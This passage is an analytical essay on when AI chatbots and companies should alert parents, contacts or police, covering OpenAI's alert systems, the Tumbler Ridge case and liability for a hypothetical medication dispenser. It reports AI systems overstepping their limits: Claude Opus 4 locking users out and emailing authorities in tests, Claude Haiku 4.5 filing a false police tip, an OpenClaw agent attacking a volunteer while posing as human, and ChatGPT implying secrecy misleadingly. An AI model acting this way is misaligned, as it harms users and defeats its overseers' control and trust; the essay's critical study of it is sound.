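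In July 2026, OpenAI also began alerting parents when it bans their child's account for violent activity, according to an update at the top of *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of its original parental controls announcement. OpenAI doesn't intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In Engadget's example, the parent receives an "important update" and has to click through to learn that OpenAI has deactivated the account over acts of violence.

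For adults, OpenAI offers something much closer to an agreed overseer. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a user can choose one adult to hear about serious concerns over self-harm. That person must accept the role. If the automatic system flags a conversation, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start talking to the contact herself. A reviewer then decides whether to send the alert.

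This handles consent well. The user chooses the recipient while she is well, can change her mind, and has a chance to speak first. It doesn't help someone who has nobody to choose or who never opens the settings page.

### What happened when testers looked for alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested alerts to parents by sending 450 prompts from one 13-year-old's account after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number. The linked parent account received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating.

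The figure of two alerts in 450 prompts makes the system look worse than it was. All the prompts came from the same account, and a parent needs to be told only once that a child is in danger. Many prompts also concerned conditions that the alerts don't cover. Each alert arrived within an hour of testing on its topic. Another account had also produced two alerts before the launch, but they came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message.

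The results from new accounts are more worrying. Testers created more than a dozen accounts, linked each to a parent account and posed as four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. One of these teenagers asked for a plan to end her life and another asked how to cut herself more deeply. No parent account received an alert. The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of troubling history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would get little protection the first time she mentioned suicide.

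OpenAI disputes this, mainly on two grounds, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It says that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking accounts can take several hours because the company checks that it isn't connecting a child to the wrong adult. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts.

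The first objection has some force for eating disorders, because those alerts started only on 10 September, partway through the testing. It is much weaker for suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI's alerts had covered since September 2025. The second objection could explain the missing alerts on accounts that testers used soon after linking, but not the missing alerts on other accounts. It also reveals a gap, because a parent who links accounts out of fear for her child that night may get no alerts until the morning. The institute's explanation about account history is plausible but unproven. Testers could check it more cleanly by waiting a day after linking, then comparing new accounts with old ones that had discussed only schoolwork.

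ChatGPT's replies matter as much as the alerts because they also reach teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account. On 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, ChatGPT offered a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource 74% of the time, down from 77% before the launch. It mentioned a crisis hotline in 23% of replies, down from 33%, but told the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94%, up from 87%. It also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that didn't need them, which risks alert fatigue.

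ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, although her account had parental alerts turned on. This may be literally true, since OpenAI would contact them, but a teenager would take it as a promise of secrecy. The statement fails the disclosure test, and after the first alert she would stop trusting anything else ChatGPT told her about getting help.

One of the invented teenagers was a 14-year-old living with an abusive father. A tester, writing as her, warned that her dad would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting her father might have been worse. She needed a child protection service or another adult, and the system could notify only the linked parent.

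### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to police figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its fullest account of that decision is a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). An automatic system detected the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. The law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, cites reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the material and that some wanted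 to contact the police (*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*). OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff considered contacting the police and decided against it.

OpenAI says the account didn't meet its threshold, which required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company also told the press that referring people too readily can distress young users when officers turn up unannounced.

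That threshold depended on both how likely the violence was and how soon it would happen. The shooting came nearly eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it perfectly could still have decided it wasn't imminent. The California court's rule for therapists covers serious danger even when it isn't imminent, and Poddar waited about two months. Requiring imminence makes sense when deciding whether to send armed officers tonight, but a lack of imminence is a poor reason to tell nobody.

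The ban also left OpenAI with less information about her. She had a second account that the company's system for catching repeat offenders missed, and OpenAI found it only after police released her name. Parental alerts couldn't have helped, because OpenAI launched them three months after the ban and didn't extend them to violence until the following summer.

OpenAI says that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases, and that reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that under these rules the company would have reported the June account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The company wrote in its letter that it had made some of the changes "several months" earlier, but it didn't answer when Global News asked for exact dates. The AI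 minister later announced that OpenAI would recheck old cases against the new standard, but the company did not specifically confirm this to the technology news site BetaKit (BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

Outsiders can't judge whether the original decision was reasonable without seeing the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026). In October, the company challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026). Nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the shooting, given that Poddar killed Tarasoff even after campus police spoke to him.

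### Should companies report more?

The case for reporting more is that a chatbot company may be the only one that has seen the warning signs. Parents, teachers and doctors can't act on a conversation they don't know about. Banning the user doesn't alert them, and it may remove the only place where the user was talking.

The strongest argument against reporting users is the harm to people flagged by mistake. Most flags for a rare danger are false, as with the drowsiness alarm. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so wrongly reporting one in 100,000 of them each week would send police to more than 10,000 homes a week. Some of those visits would go badly, particularly for people in a mental health crisis, and others would teach lonely people to keep quiet.

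Some evidence suggests that reporting rules silence people. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. Dangerous patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating them. The figure is shaky because such a comparison can't fully account for other differences between states, but it gives serious reason to doubt that more reports mean fewer deaths. For parental alerts, the nearest evidence is a 2002 survey by Diane Reddy and colleagues of 950 girls at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinics had to tell parents about prescribed contraceptives, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services or delay testing or treatment. The girls might not have done what they said, and girls may feel differently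 about suicide than about contraception.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) wants the companies to be more open rather than to report more users. Openness would help to settle the dispute, which depends largely on numbers that only the companies hold, such as how many reported users proved to be dangerous. It would also let users decide what to confide. Anthropic has the same problem with openness as OpenAI. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two reports by Anthropic to police within six weeks and criticises the lack of a published threshold for either. One concerned an alleged threat to Anthropic's own chief executive, which the company could hardly judge neutrally.

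A company that has read a credible threat to kill people should report it, whatever the law requires, because publishing a threshold for reporting doesn't by itself protect the next victim. But evidence that people stay silent when they fear being reported is a reason to report only a narrow set of threats to the police, and to contact people with less power first whenever the danger allows it.

### When the AI does the reporting

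In the cases so far, software flagged a concern and people decided whether to report it. An AI with email or a web browser could report it without a person making that decision.

Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes tests in which the model had access to a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user and an instruction to take initiative. The model sometimes locked the user out of systems, or emailed the press and law enforcement. In one test it found plans to falsify a drug trial's safety data and wrote to the US drug regulator. Earlier models had done similar things, but less readily.

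The scenarios were artificial, and ordinary chatbot users don't give a model these tools or instructions. The reaction was still fierce. One software founder quoted by VentureBeat said he would never give the model access to his computer. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly raised the more important objection that false positives would endanger real people, especially curious ones who ask odd questions.

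Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude basically rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once other options have run out, but it thinks Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. Claude can still object and refuse to take part.

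This rule has a real drawback. If the dispenser sends thirty alerts about the woman, the hospital's managers could delete them and tell the regulator that she took every tablet. Everyone the dispenser is allowed to notify would then be involved in the cover-up. Most people would praise a nurse in that position for going to the regulator.

The nurse, though, can ask a colleague whether the records have moved to another system. She has a reason to check because she risks her job if she is wrong, and the regulator can question her. The dispenser may detect only an empty folder. Someone with a grudge could also plant false records for it to find. If the software misreads one kind of empty folder, it will wrongly report every hospital that has one.

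A better answer is to authorise the report beforehand. The hospital could agree, or the law could require, that copies of unanswered alerts go to an independent patient-safety officer. The dispenser would then not have to judge anyone's guilt, and managers couldn't suppress the alerts by ignoring them.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The Fortune article mentioned earlier includes this among its examples of unintended actions. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. The police were angrier that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the mistake, a delay they called "unacceptable".

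This case is weak evidence about whistleblowing, because the model had no real crime to report, but it is better evidence about safeguards. A rule against whistleblowing covers what a model does when it believes it has found wrongdoing, so a model that fills in a police form for another reason may never apply it. A tool that can't submit forms to police without a person's approval would stop both kinds of report. The case also shows the danger of relying on the recipient to filter out mistakes, since a less obviously false tip might have sent detectives to somebody's house.

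### A graded order of escalation

The table sets out an order for chatbots and similar systems. The evidence required rises with the power of the recipient.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person directly, and offer a helpline or other support | Any sign of danger, even an ambiguous remark | The AI |
| Have a trained person read the conversation | A statement or pattern that would be serious if sincere | The AI |
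| Tell a contact the person chose in advance | A reviewer finds a real possibility of serious harm | The reviewer |
| Tell a parent, if the person is a child | The same, and no sign that the parent is part of the danger | The reviewer |
| Call an ambulance, a crisis team or child protection | Probable serious harm that the person's family or chosen contact can't prevent, or may cause | The reviewer and a clinician or child-protection specialist |
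| Tell the police | A credible threat to others, with some support beyond one angry message, such as a target, a weapon or repeated planning | Two reviewers, one of them a specialist in threats |

How soon the violence might happen should determine how fast the company acts and what it asks the police to do. A reviewer should skip any steps there isn't time for. If a user writes that he has a gun and is outside a named school, the company should ring the police at once, without waiting for a second opinion. When a threat is credible but has no date, the company can ask the police to make enquiries and state plainly what it doesn't know, so that they don't send an armed team to someone who has only written about a weapon.

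The AI should normally tell the person before it tells anyone else, as Trusted Contact does. This gives her a chance to explain a misunderstanding or make the report herself. It should not warn her first if that would increase the danger, for example by leading an attacker to act sooner or letting an abusive parent find out what a child has disclosed. As with the dispenser, the AI should never use the report to bargain.

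After banning an account for violence, a company should review whether to take the remaining steps. Based on the public facts, the June 2025 account warranted at least the second step, which it reached. OpenAI hasn't released the conversations needed to judge whether the account warranted the last step, although it would under the company's revised rules.

This order doesn't cover regulators, because they deal with organisations rather than with a person in danger. Before a report goes to a regulator, somebody independent of the suspected wrongdoing should check the original records and look for an innocent explanation. The AI can collect the records and send them through a channel that the deployer or the law has set up. If no such channel exists, a person should decide whether to make the report and, if so, make it under their own name.

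## Who can answer for another person's choice

However well a hospital arranges its reminders and alerts, some patients will still refuse their tablets and come to harm. A simple argument says that neither the hospital nor its dispenser is responsible when that happens:

1. A party is responsible only for what it controls.
2. Neither the hospital nor the dispenser controls whether the woman takes her tablet.
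3. So neither of them is responsible if she refuses it, or for what her refusal leads to.

The conclusion is roughly right for a well-informed adult whom everyone has treated properly. But both premises need qualifying, because as stated they would also excuse a hospital that never sent a reminder.

### How much control responsibility requires

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, illustrates them with a driver turning right. The driver has guidance control because he steers the car in the normal way. He also has regulative control if he could have steered it somewhere else. Suppose the steering is faulty, and the car would have gone right whatever he tried. He lacks regulative control, but he still has guidance control because he never tried to go another way and the fault made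 no difference. Fischer holds that guidance control is enough for responsibility, so a party can be responsible for a result it had no power to change.

Responsibility is harder to judge when someone fails to act. In one of Fischer's examples, John sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer concludes that John isn't responsible for failing to save the child, though he may well be responsible for not trying. In another example, which Fischer takes from Randolph Clarke, Sam forgets that he promised to babysit. A mad scientist was ready to stop him from remembering, but never had to. Sam couldn't have kept his promise either, yet he does seem responsible for not turning up.

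Fischer separates these cases by keeping the actual circumstances fixed and asking whether a different action would have changed the result. The sharks were in the water, so swimming out would have failed. The scientist did nothing, so Fischer disregards him. If Sam had remembered, he would have turned up.

Suppose the hospital lets the dispenser's battery run out, and the woman gets no reminder. If she forgot her tablet and would have taken it when reminded, the hospital is responsible for the missed dose. If she had firmly decided against taking it, a reminder would not have changed the outcome, as in the example of the sharks, and the hospital is responsible only for failing to remind her.

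A hospital also has more control over a group of patients than over any one of them. In the statin trial described earlier, messaging patients led to about one extra refill for every 40 people. A hospital that stopped messaging 10,000 similar patients could expect about 250 fewer refills. It would be responsible for that drop, even though it couldn't say which patients would have responded.

*Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences* objects that Fischer and Ravizza's account can't handle ordinary results that several people cause together. Persuasion shows why this might be a problem. Fischer keeps other people's behaviour fixed when he tests whether an action made a difference, which is sensible for bystanders. But a reminder works by changing what its recipient does, so the test has to let the recipient's response vary. Somebody then has to estimate what the recipient would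 have done without the reminder, which is often a guess.

Some philosophers base responsibility on the attitude that someone's conduct expresses, rather than on control. *Agency without Action* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2024) contrasts these "quality of will" accounts with control-based theories. Managers who delete thirty alerts about a patient show the same disregard for her whether or not she would have listened to a nurse.

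### When a free choice comes between an act and a harm

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré offer the best support for the claim that nobody else controls the woman's choice. In their view, a person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves an earlier party of responsibility for the harm that follows. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) describes how the House of Lords adopted this principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man supplied a drug to an addict who injected himself with it. The Lords held that the supplier didn't cause the injection, because the addict was an informed adult who made his own decision.

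Other cases fit the principle badly. In *Blaue*, a stabbing victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. Her refusal was fully deliberate, but the court still held her attacker responsible for her death. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who was left in constant pain and later obtained euthanasia in Belgium. The Court of Appeal decided that a jury could consider a murder charge, but the jury convicted her only of a lesser offence.

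*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers the approach of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that the more a person's reaction is to be expected, the less likely it is to break the connection between an earlier act and the harm. How strongly the earlier act pushed the person toward that reaction also matters. Almost anyone might despair after what Wallace did to her victim, so she was partly responsible for his decision to die.

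Feinberg's principle doesn't make hospitals responsible for every patient who refuses tablets, even though such refusals are common. An expectable reaction only preserves a connection that already exists. Blaue had that connection because he had inflicted the wound, whereas the hospital didn't give the woman high blood pressure. But if the hospital prescribed too high a dose, and it made her so dizzy that she gave up her tablets, her refusal would be an expectable reaction to the hospital's own mistake.

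How someone influences a choice also matters. Glanville Williams's *Finis for Novus Actus* (1989) quotes Hart and Honoré's view that an instigator causes someone else's crime only if he uses threats, lies or authority. Bribes and disinterested advice create a weaker link. Suppose the dispenser, to keep the woman in a good mood, tells her that a month without tablets is harmless. Her refusal is then uninformed, and the hospital can't use it as an excuse. Ruling out lies and threats therefore protects the hospital as well as its patients.

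The philosopher Blomberg goes further, arguing that someone can be fully blameworthy for a killing that another person carries out freely and intentionally. Blomberg allows that the law might have other reasons to let the first person off. If this is right, other people can still be responsible for the result of someone's free choice, and the woman's right to refuse doesn't settle how much the people around her have to answer for.

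### People who do answer for others' choices

Legal responsibility doesn't always require control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that employers are responsible for their employees' wrongs, and owners for a dangerous dog's bite, because they bear the risk of what the employee or dog does. The law can also hold people responsible for advising, encouraging or deceiving others, and for failing to warn or rescue them.

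If a swimmer ignores a red flag and drowns, the lifeguard answers for whether he raised the flag, kept watch and went in after the swimmer, but not for the swimmer's decision to swim. An adviser similarly answers for whether the advice was sound, though the client decides whether to follow it. Parents answer for more, because they have power over their children and a young child can't yet make a fully informed choice. For the same reasons, a teacher answers for more when a 13-year-old refuses to work than a nurse does when a competent adult refuses a tablet.

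People can also become responsible because others rely on them. In *Field*, the Court of Appeal imagined a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to help if he gets into trouble. The swimmer chooses to go, but the empty promise makes his choice more dangerous than he thinks. A hospital could do something similar without meaning to. If it tells the woman's daughter that the dispenser will handle the tablets, the daughter may stop ringing every morning to ask about them.

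So even when an adult decides freely, the party that tried to influence her can be responsible for:

- the attempt it made, including whether it made one at all
- the foreseeable effects of how it influenced her, such as a fall after it frightened her into taking tablets that made her dizzy
- failing to call on someone who could have helped

It is hard to show that someone's failure to get help caused a death. In *Broughton*, a man brought drugs to a festival at his girlfriend's request. She reacted badly and died after he failed for hours to get effective help. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at about 90%. The Court of Appeal overturned the man's manslaughter conviction because that figure left a realistic possibility that she would have died anyway.

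In the invented figures used earlier, a nurse's call solves the problem a quarter of the time, so by the standard in *Broughton*, no prosecutor could prove that a missing alert had caused a stroke. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explores whether the law should treat the loss of a good chance as enough. Depriving someone of her best chance of help is a serious thing to answer for, whatever the criminal courts decide.

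### What a dispenser can promise

Promise theory, which the computer scientist Mark Burgess first applied to self-managing software, gives a practical version of the control argument. Its basic rule is that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another (Burgess, 2026, *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*). An agent here is anything that acts independently, and a promise is any signal of what it will do. Even a door handle's shape counts as a promise that it will open the door, so a dispenser can make promises without being a moral agent.

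On this view, nobody but the woman can promise that she will take her tablets. A company that sells the hospital "90% adherence" is promising other people's behaviour. The hospital could replace that with promises that each party is able to keep:

| Party | What it can promise |
|---|---|
| Dispenser | To remind her at eight, describe the risks accurately, record refusals and send alerts |
| Nurse | To ring within a day of an alert and ask what is wrong |
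| Doctor | To review the prescription if she reports a side effect |
| Hospital | To give the nurse enough time for calls, and to check the dispenser's records |
| The woman | To take the tablet, or to say when she has decided against it |

The company can still offer a guarantee, as long as it promises only what it will do itself, such as give a refund if adherence falls below 90%. Writing the promises out also exposes gaps. If nobody has promised to answer alerts at weekends, the alerts the dispenser is meant to send achieve little on a Saturday.

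Burgess draws a more doubtful conclusion, the Downstream Principle. A receiver can always refuse what a provider offers, so the receiver is responsible for getting what it needs, if necessary from several providers. This suits software that can switch between servers. But the woman may have only one dispenser and no way to check what it tells her, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for believing its lies.

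The principle also doesn't settle who is ultimately responsible. Burgess gives the AI agent ultimate responsibility for shielding users from harm, the owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the user final responsibility for using the service. Promise theory is more useful for writing a clear contract than for assigning blame afterwards.

### Whether the AI can answer for itself

Burgess imagines society treating AI agents first as objects, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals. People often want to hold the machine responsible because they worry that nobody else can be. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines can't in principle predict what those machines will do, so it is wrong to hold them responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept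 a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The best reply is that people can foresee a kind of behaviour without foreseeing each instance. The manufacturer may not know exactly what its dispenser will say, but the experiments described earlier show that training on compliance can teach a model to make false claims. A manufacturer that trains its dispenser this way is therefore responsible for taking that risk. A legal gap can also be closed by deciding in advance who bears the risk, as the law does with dog owners.

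A refusal raises a different problem from the one that worried Matthias, because the woman can ignore even a predictable device, such as an old-fashioned alarm clock. Making the dispenser more predictable would help explain its actions but wouldn't give anyone control over her choice.

Could the dispenser itself be responsible? Porter and colleagues denied earlier that an AI system is a moral agent, because it can't choose to act differently. Fischer's account requires that behaviour come from the agent's own mechanism and respond to reasons in a reasonably coherent way. That makes Porter's reason weak, since an agent can meet both conditions without being able to act differently. A modern language model responds to many reasons, so the dispute is about whether the mechanism is the model's own or belongs to the company that trained it.

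Answerability requires more than moral agency. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that some body must also be able to demand information, discuss it with the party concerned, and impose a sanction. A dispenser could supply records and answer questions about them, but it has no money or career to lose through a sanction. Kun allows the developer or operator to answer instead, which solves the problem when one of them can be found.

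*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) explains why this solution is incomplete. A nurse who is tempted to falsify a record knows beforehand that she could lose her job for it. When an AI falsifies a record, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. A fine may lead the hospital to buy a better system, but it doesn't deter the dispenser when the dispenser acts.

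DeBardeleben therefore accepts that organisations should be liable, but wants them to respond by setting up controls before anything goes wrong. In particular, the process that proposes an action shouldn't be the only one to approve and audit it. The separate tablet counter suggested earlier would be one such check. Giving the AI something to lose might make matters worse, because it could then have a reason to hide its mistakes or resist being switched off. For example, a dispenser trying to avoid being replaced for refusing too often would have a motive to hide its refusals.

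*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that in some arrangements no amount of effort can make anyone accountable. It calls this constitutive unaccountability and draws 20 conditions for it from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. The conditions include an AI that can't be sanctioned, an AI that lacks moral capacities, and a person who has formal responsibility without the authority to act. A nurse who receives every alert but can't get a doctor to review a prescription would be in that last position.

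The paper found 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent presented itself as human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it.

The case shows how accountability can fail, but "regardless of effort" is too strong. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. Requiring every agent to have a registered operator would be such a change. Several of their conditions, such as divided responsibility and pressure to make a profit, would also exist in an ordinary hospital that can explain what it did.

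The case for making an AI legally answerable is strongest when it has no operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper proposes treating some such agents as legal persons, with only the rights and duties that serve a practical purpose. Courts already allow claims against a ship, and can have it seized and sold if its owners don't appear. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or shut down its software without deciding whether it is conscious.

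Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent might copy itself and return under a new identity, so the scheme would need identities that are hard to shed. They also suggest that agents could hold a fund to cover damage, modelled on the money that Roman slave owners set aside for a slave's business dealings. The Roman fund limited what the owner had to pay, which is a good reason not to extend the idea to medication dispensers, since a hospital could put a small sum in the dispenser's name and tell a grieving family to sue the dispenser rather than the hospital.

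### A patient who refused and died

Suppose everyone does their part well. The dispenser reminds the woman politely and tells her the truth about her risk of a stroke. She says the tablets make her dizzy. After her third refusal, the dispenser tells her it is alerting the nurse, as they had agreed. The nurse rings the same day. A doctor lowers the dose and the dizziness stops, but the woman still refuses. She explains that she is 78 and has had enough of tablets. She can describe the risk in her own words, and the doctor is satisfied that she has the capacity to decide. The dispenser stops asking, and four months later she dies of a stroke.

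Her refusal may well have been a cause of her death, but she isn't to blame, because the decision was hers to make. The dispenser, the nurse and the doctor all made a proper attempt, and nobody failed to call for help. The hospital still owes her family an explanation that shows them what the dispenser said, when the nurse rang and how the doctor assessed her capacity. Small changes to the story would make somebody more responsible.

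| What happened instead | Who has more to answer for |
|---|---|
| The dispenser told her that missing tablets was harmless | The manufacturer and the hospital, because her decision wasn't informed |
| The alert about her dizziness never arrived | Whoever failed to test the alerts, because she lost the chance of a better prescription |
| The nurse had 400 patients and no time to ring | The managers who gave her a job she couldn't do |
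| The hospital told her daughter that it had the tablets in hand | The hospital, because the daughter stopped checking |
| She refused because she wrongly believed she was cured | The hospital, if there were signs of this and nobody talked to her about it |

Her family may find it hard to accept that nobody is to blame. But a hospital that took the blame for every death after a refusal would have a strong reason to stop patients from refusing. The easiest ways to do that are guilt, fear and threats, which the hospital should keep the dispenser from using.

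The family are entitled to doubt the hospital's account, especially if most of the evidence comes from the dispenser's own records. They could check it against the doctor's notes and the phone company's record of the nurse's call.

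## Dividing liability and payment among the parties

If the family's checks show that somebody failed the woman, somebody has to pay, not just explain what happened. The cost could fall on the manufacturer that developed the dispenser, the hospital that deployed it, the nurse who oversaw it, or the woman and her family.

| Party | What it can know | What it can change | What it can insure |
|---|---|---|---|
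| Manufacturer | How the software behaves across thousands of homes | Training, messages and alerts, for every patient at once | Injuries its product causes, with the premium spread over all its sales |
| Hospital | Each patient's prescriptions, and how many alerts go unanswered | Who gets a dispenser, the reporting rules and the number of nurses | Its own negligence and its employees' |
| Nurse | What the alerts say and what patients tell her | Whom she rings first, and whether she tells managers she can't cope | Very little alone, so she relies on her employer's cover |
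| The woman | Why she doesn't want the tablet and how it makes her feel | Whether she takes it | Her life, perhaps, but not the quality of the dispenser |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. His rule should apply only to costs that arise from somebody's failure. It would charge the manufacturer for harm from a false message, because the manufacturer can remove the message from every home with one update, while a nurse would first have to find out that a patient had heard it. But it would also charge the woman for her stroke, because she could have avoided it more cheaply than anyone by taking a tablet, and that would penalise a refusal she had every right to make.

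### One death, four sets of facts

Suppose the woman stops taking her tablets and dies of a stroke, and a court values her family's loss at €200,000. The percentages below are judgements about fairness, not legal rules.

| What happened | Manufacturer | Hospital | Nurse | The woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad message: the dispenser told her that a month without tablets was harmless | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
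| No escalation: the dispenser sent its alerts to a phone number that the hospital had stopped using | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignored notification: the nurse received the alert but never rang | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Informed refusal: everyone did their part and she still said no | No compensation | No compensation | No compensation | No compensation |

The manufacturer pays most for the bad message because it trained the software and could have tested what it said about missed doses. The hospital pays a smaller share because it lent the dispenser to patients without checking what the software said. If the hospital's own staff had written the message, the hospital should pay the larger share.

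The hospital made the main mistake by not updating the dead number that the alerts went to. The manufacturer still owes a share because its software kept sending messages that nobody received, without ever reporting a fault.

The hospital pays for the ignored notification whether or not the nurse was careless. If she had only three alerts that day and didn't bother to call, the hospital is liable for her carelessness as her employer and can discipline her. If she had forty alerts and time to handle only eight, the hospital itself was at fault.

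After an informed refusal, the family gets the full account described in the previous section but no money. This may seem harsh, because they have suffered the same loss as the other families. A country could decide to support every bereaved family from public funds instead.

It would also be hard to prove in a civil court that the missing alert or the ignored one caused her death. Civil courts usually require proof that the failure more likely than not caused the harm, and a nurse's call had only a 25% chance of helping. Neither her family nor any other in the same position would be compensated, so the hospital could ignore alerts for years without paying anyone.

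Some US states let a patient's family recover for a lost chance of survival instead. If a call had a 25% chance of saving her, the hospital would owe 25% of €200,000, or €50,000. Over 100 such deaths, it would pay about as much as if the court could identify the 25 patients a call would have saved. Those 25 families would get too little, and the other 75 would get money for deaths nobody could have prevented. Despite this defect, the rule is better than one under which the hospital never pays.

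### The moral crumple zone

Public blame often departs from the pattern in the table and falls on the nurse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks, but the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

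In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft and reacted wrongly to a stall they had time to correct. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

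A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that came with the car. Police suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

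Elish doesn't deny that these people made mistakes, and the Uber driver may have been watching a television programme. The idea would be useless if it excused everyone who works with a machine. A fair way to apply it is to ask whether the person had accurate information, the authority to act on it and enough time. The Uber driver had the authority to brake, but her job was to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over in an emergency, which decades of research suggest people do badly.

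The operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The operator tends to get the blame when reporters need an explanation at once, so a hospital has reason to examine its records before it comments on a nurse's conduct. These few famous accidents show how such blame arises but not how often.

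### How too many alerts make a nurse the crumple zone

Suppose the nurse oversees 400 patients, and each sets off an alert every ten days on average. She gets 40 alerts a day. A proper call takes 15 minutes, so she needs ten hours a day for calls, but the hospital has given her two. She makes eight calls a day and leaves 32 alerts unanswered, which adds up to 160 by Friday. The woman's alert has about a one in five chance of getting a call that day. If the woman dies, the record will show that the dispenser sent its alert on time and that a named nurse did nothing.

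Nguyen and colleagues list this kind of overload among their conditions for unaccountability, and distinguish it from the gradual erosion of accountability. They also cite research suggesting that some organisations benefit from such arrangements and maintain them. A hospital can do this without being cynical, because a manager who has never counted the alerts may sincerely believe the brochure's reassurance that "a nurse reviews every alert".

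The hospital can estimate how many nurses it needs to make the calls. If a nurse can spend five hours a day on calls, and the hospital schedules only four of those hours so that a busy day doesn't create a backlog, ten hours of calls require two and a half nurses. The hospital could instead reduce the number of alerts. If the dispenser combined repeated reports about the same patient and sent only eight alerts a day, half a nurse's time would be enough.

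The earlier threshold for notifying someone also needs adjusting, because it was set as if every notification were equally disruptive. Another alert takes a few minutes when the nurse has spare time, but when she is behind, it delays somebody else's call until the next day. The dispenser should therefore require a stronger reason to send an alert when she is behind.

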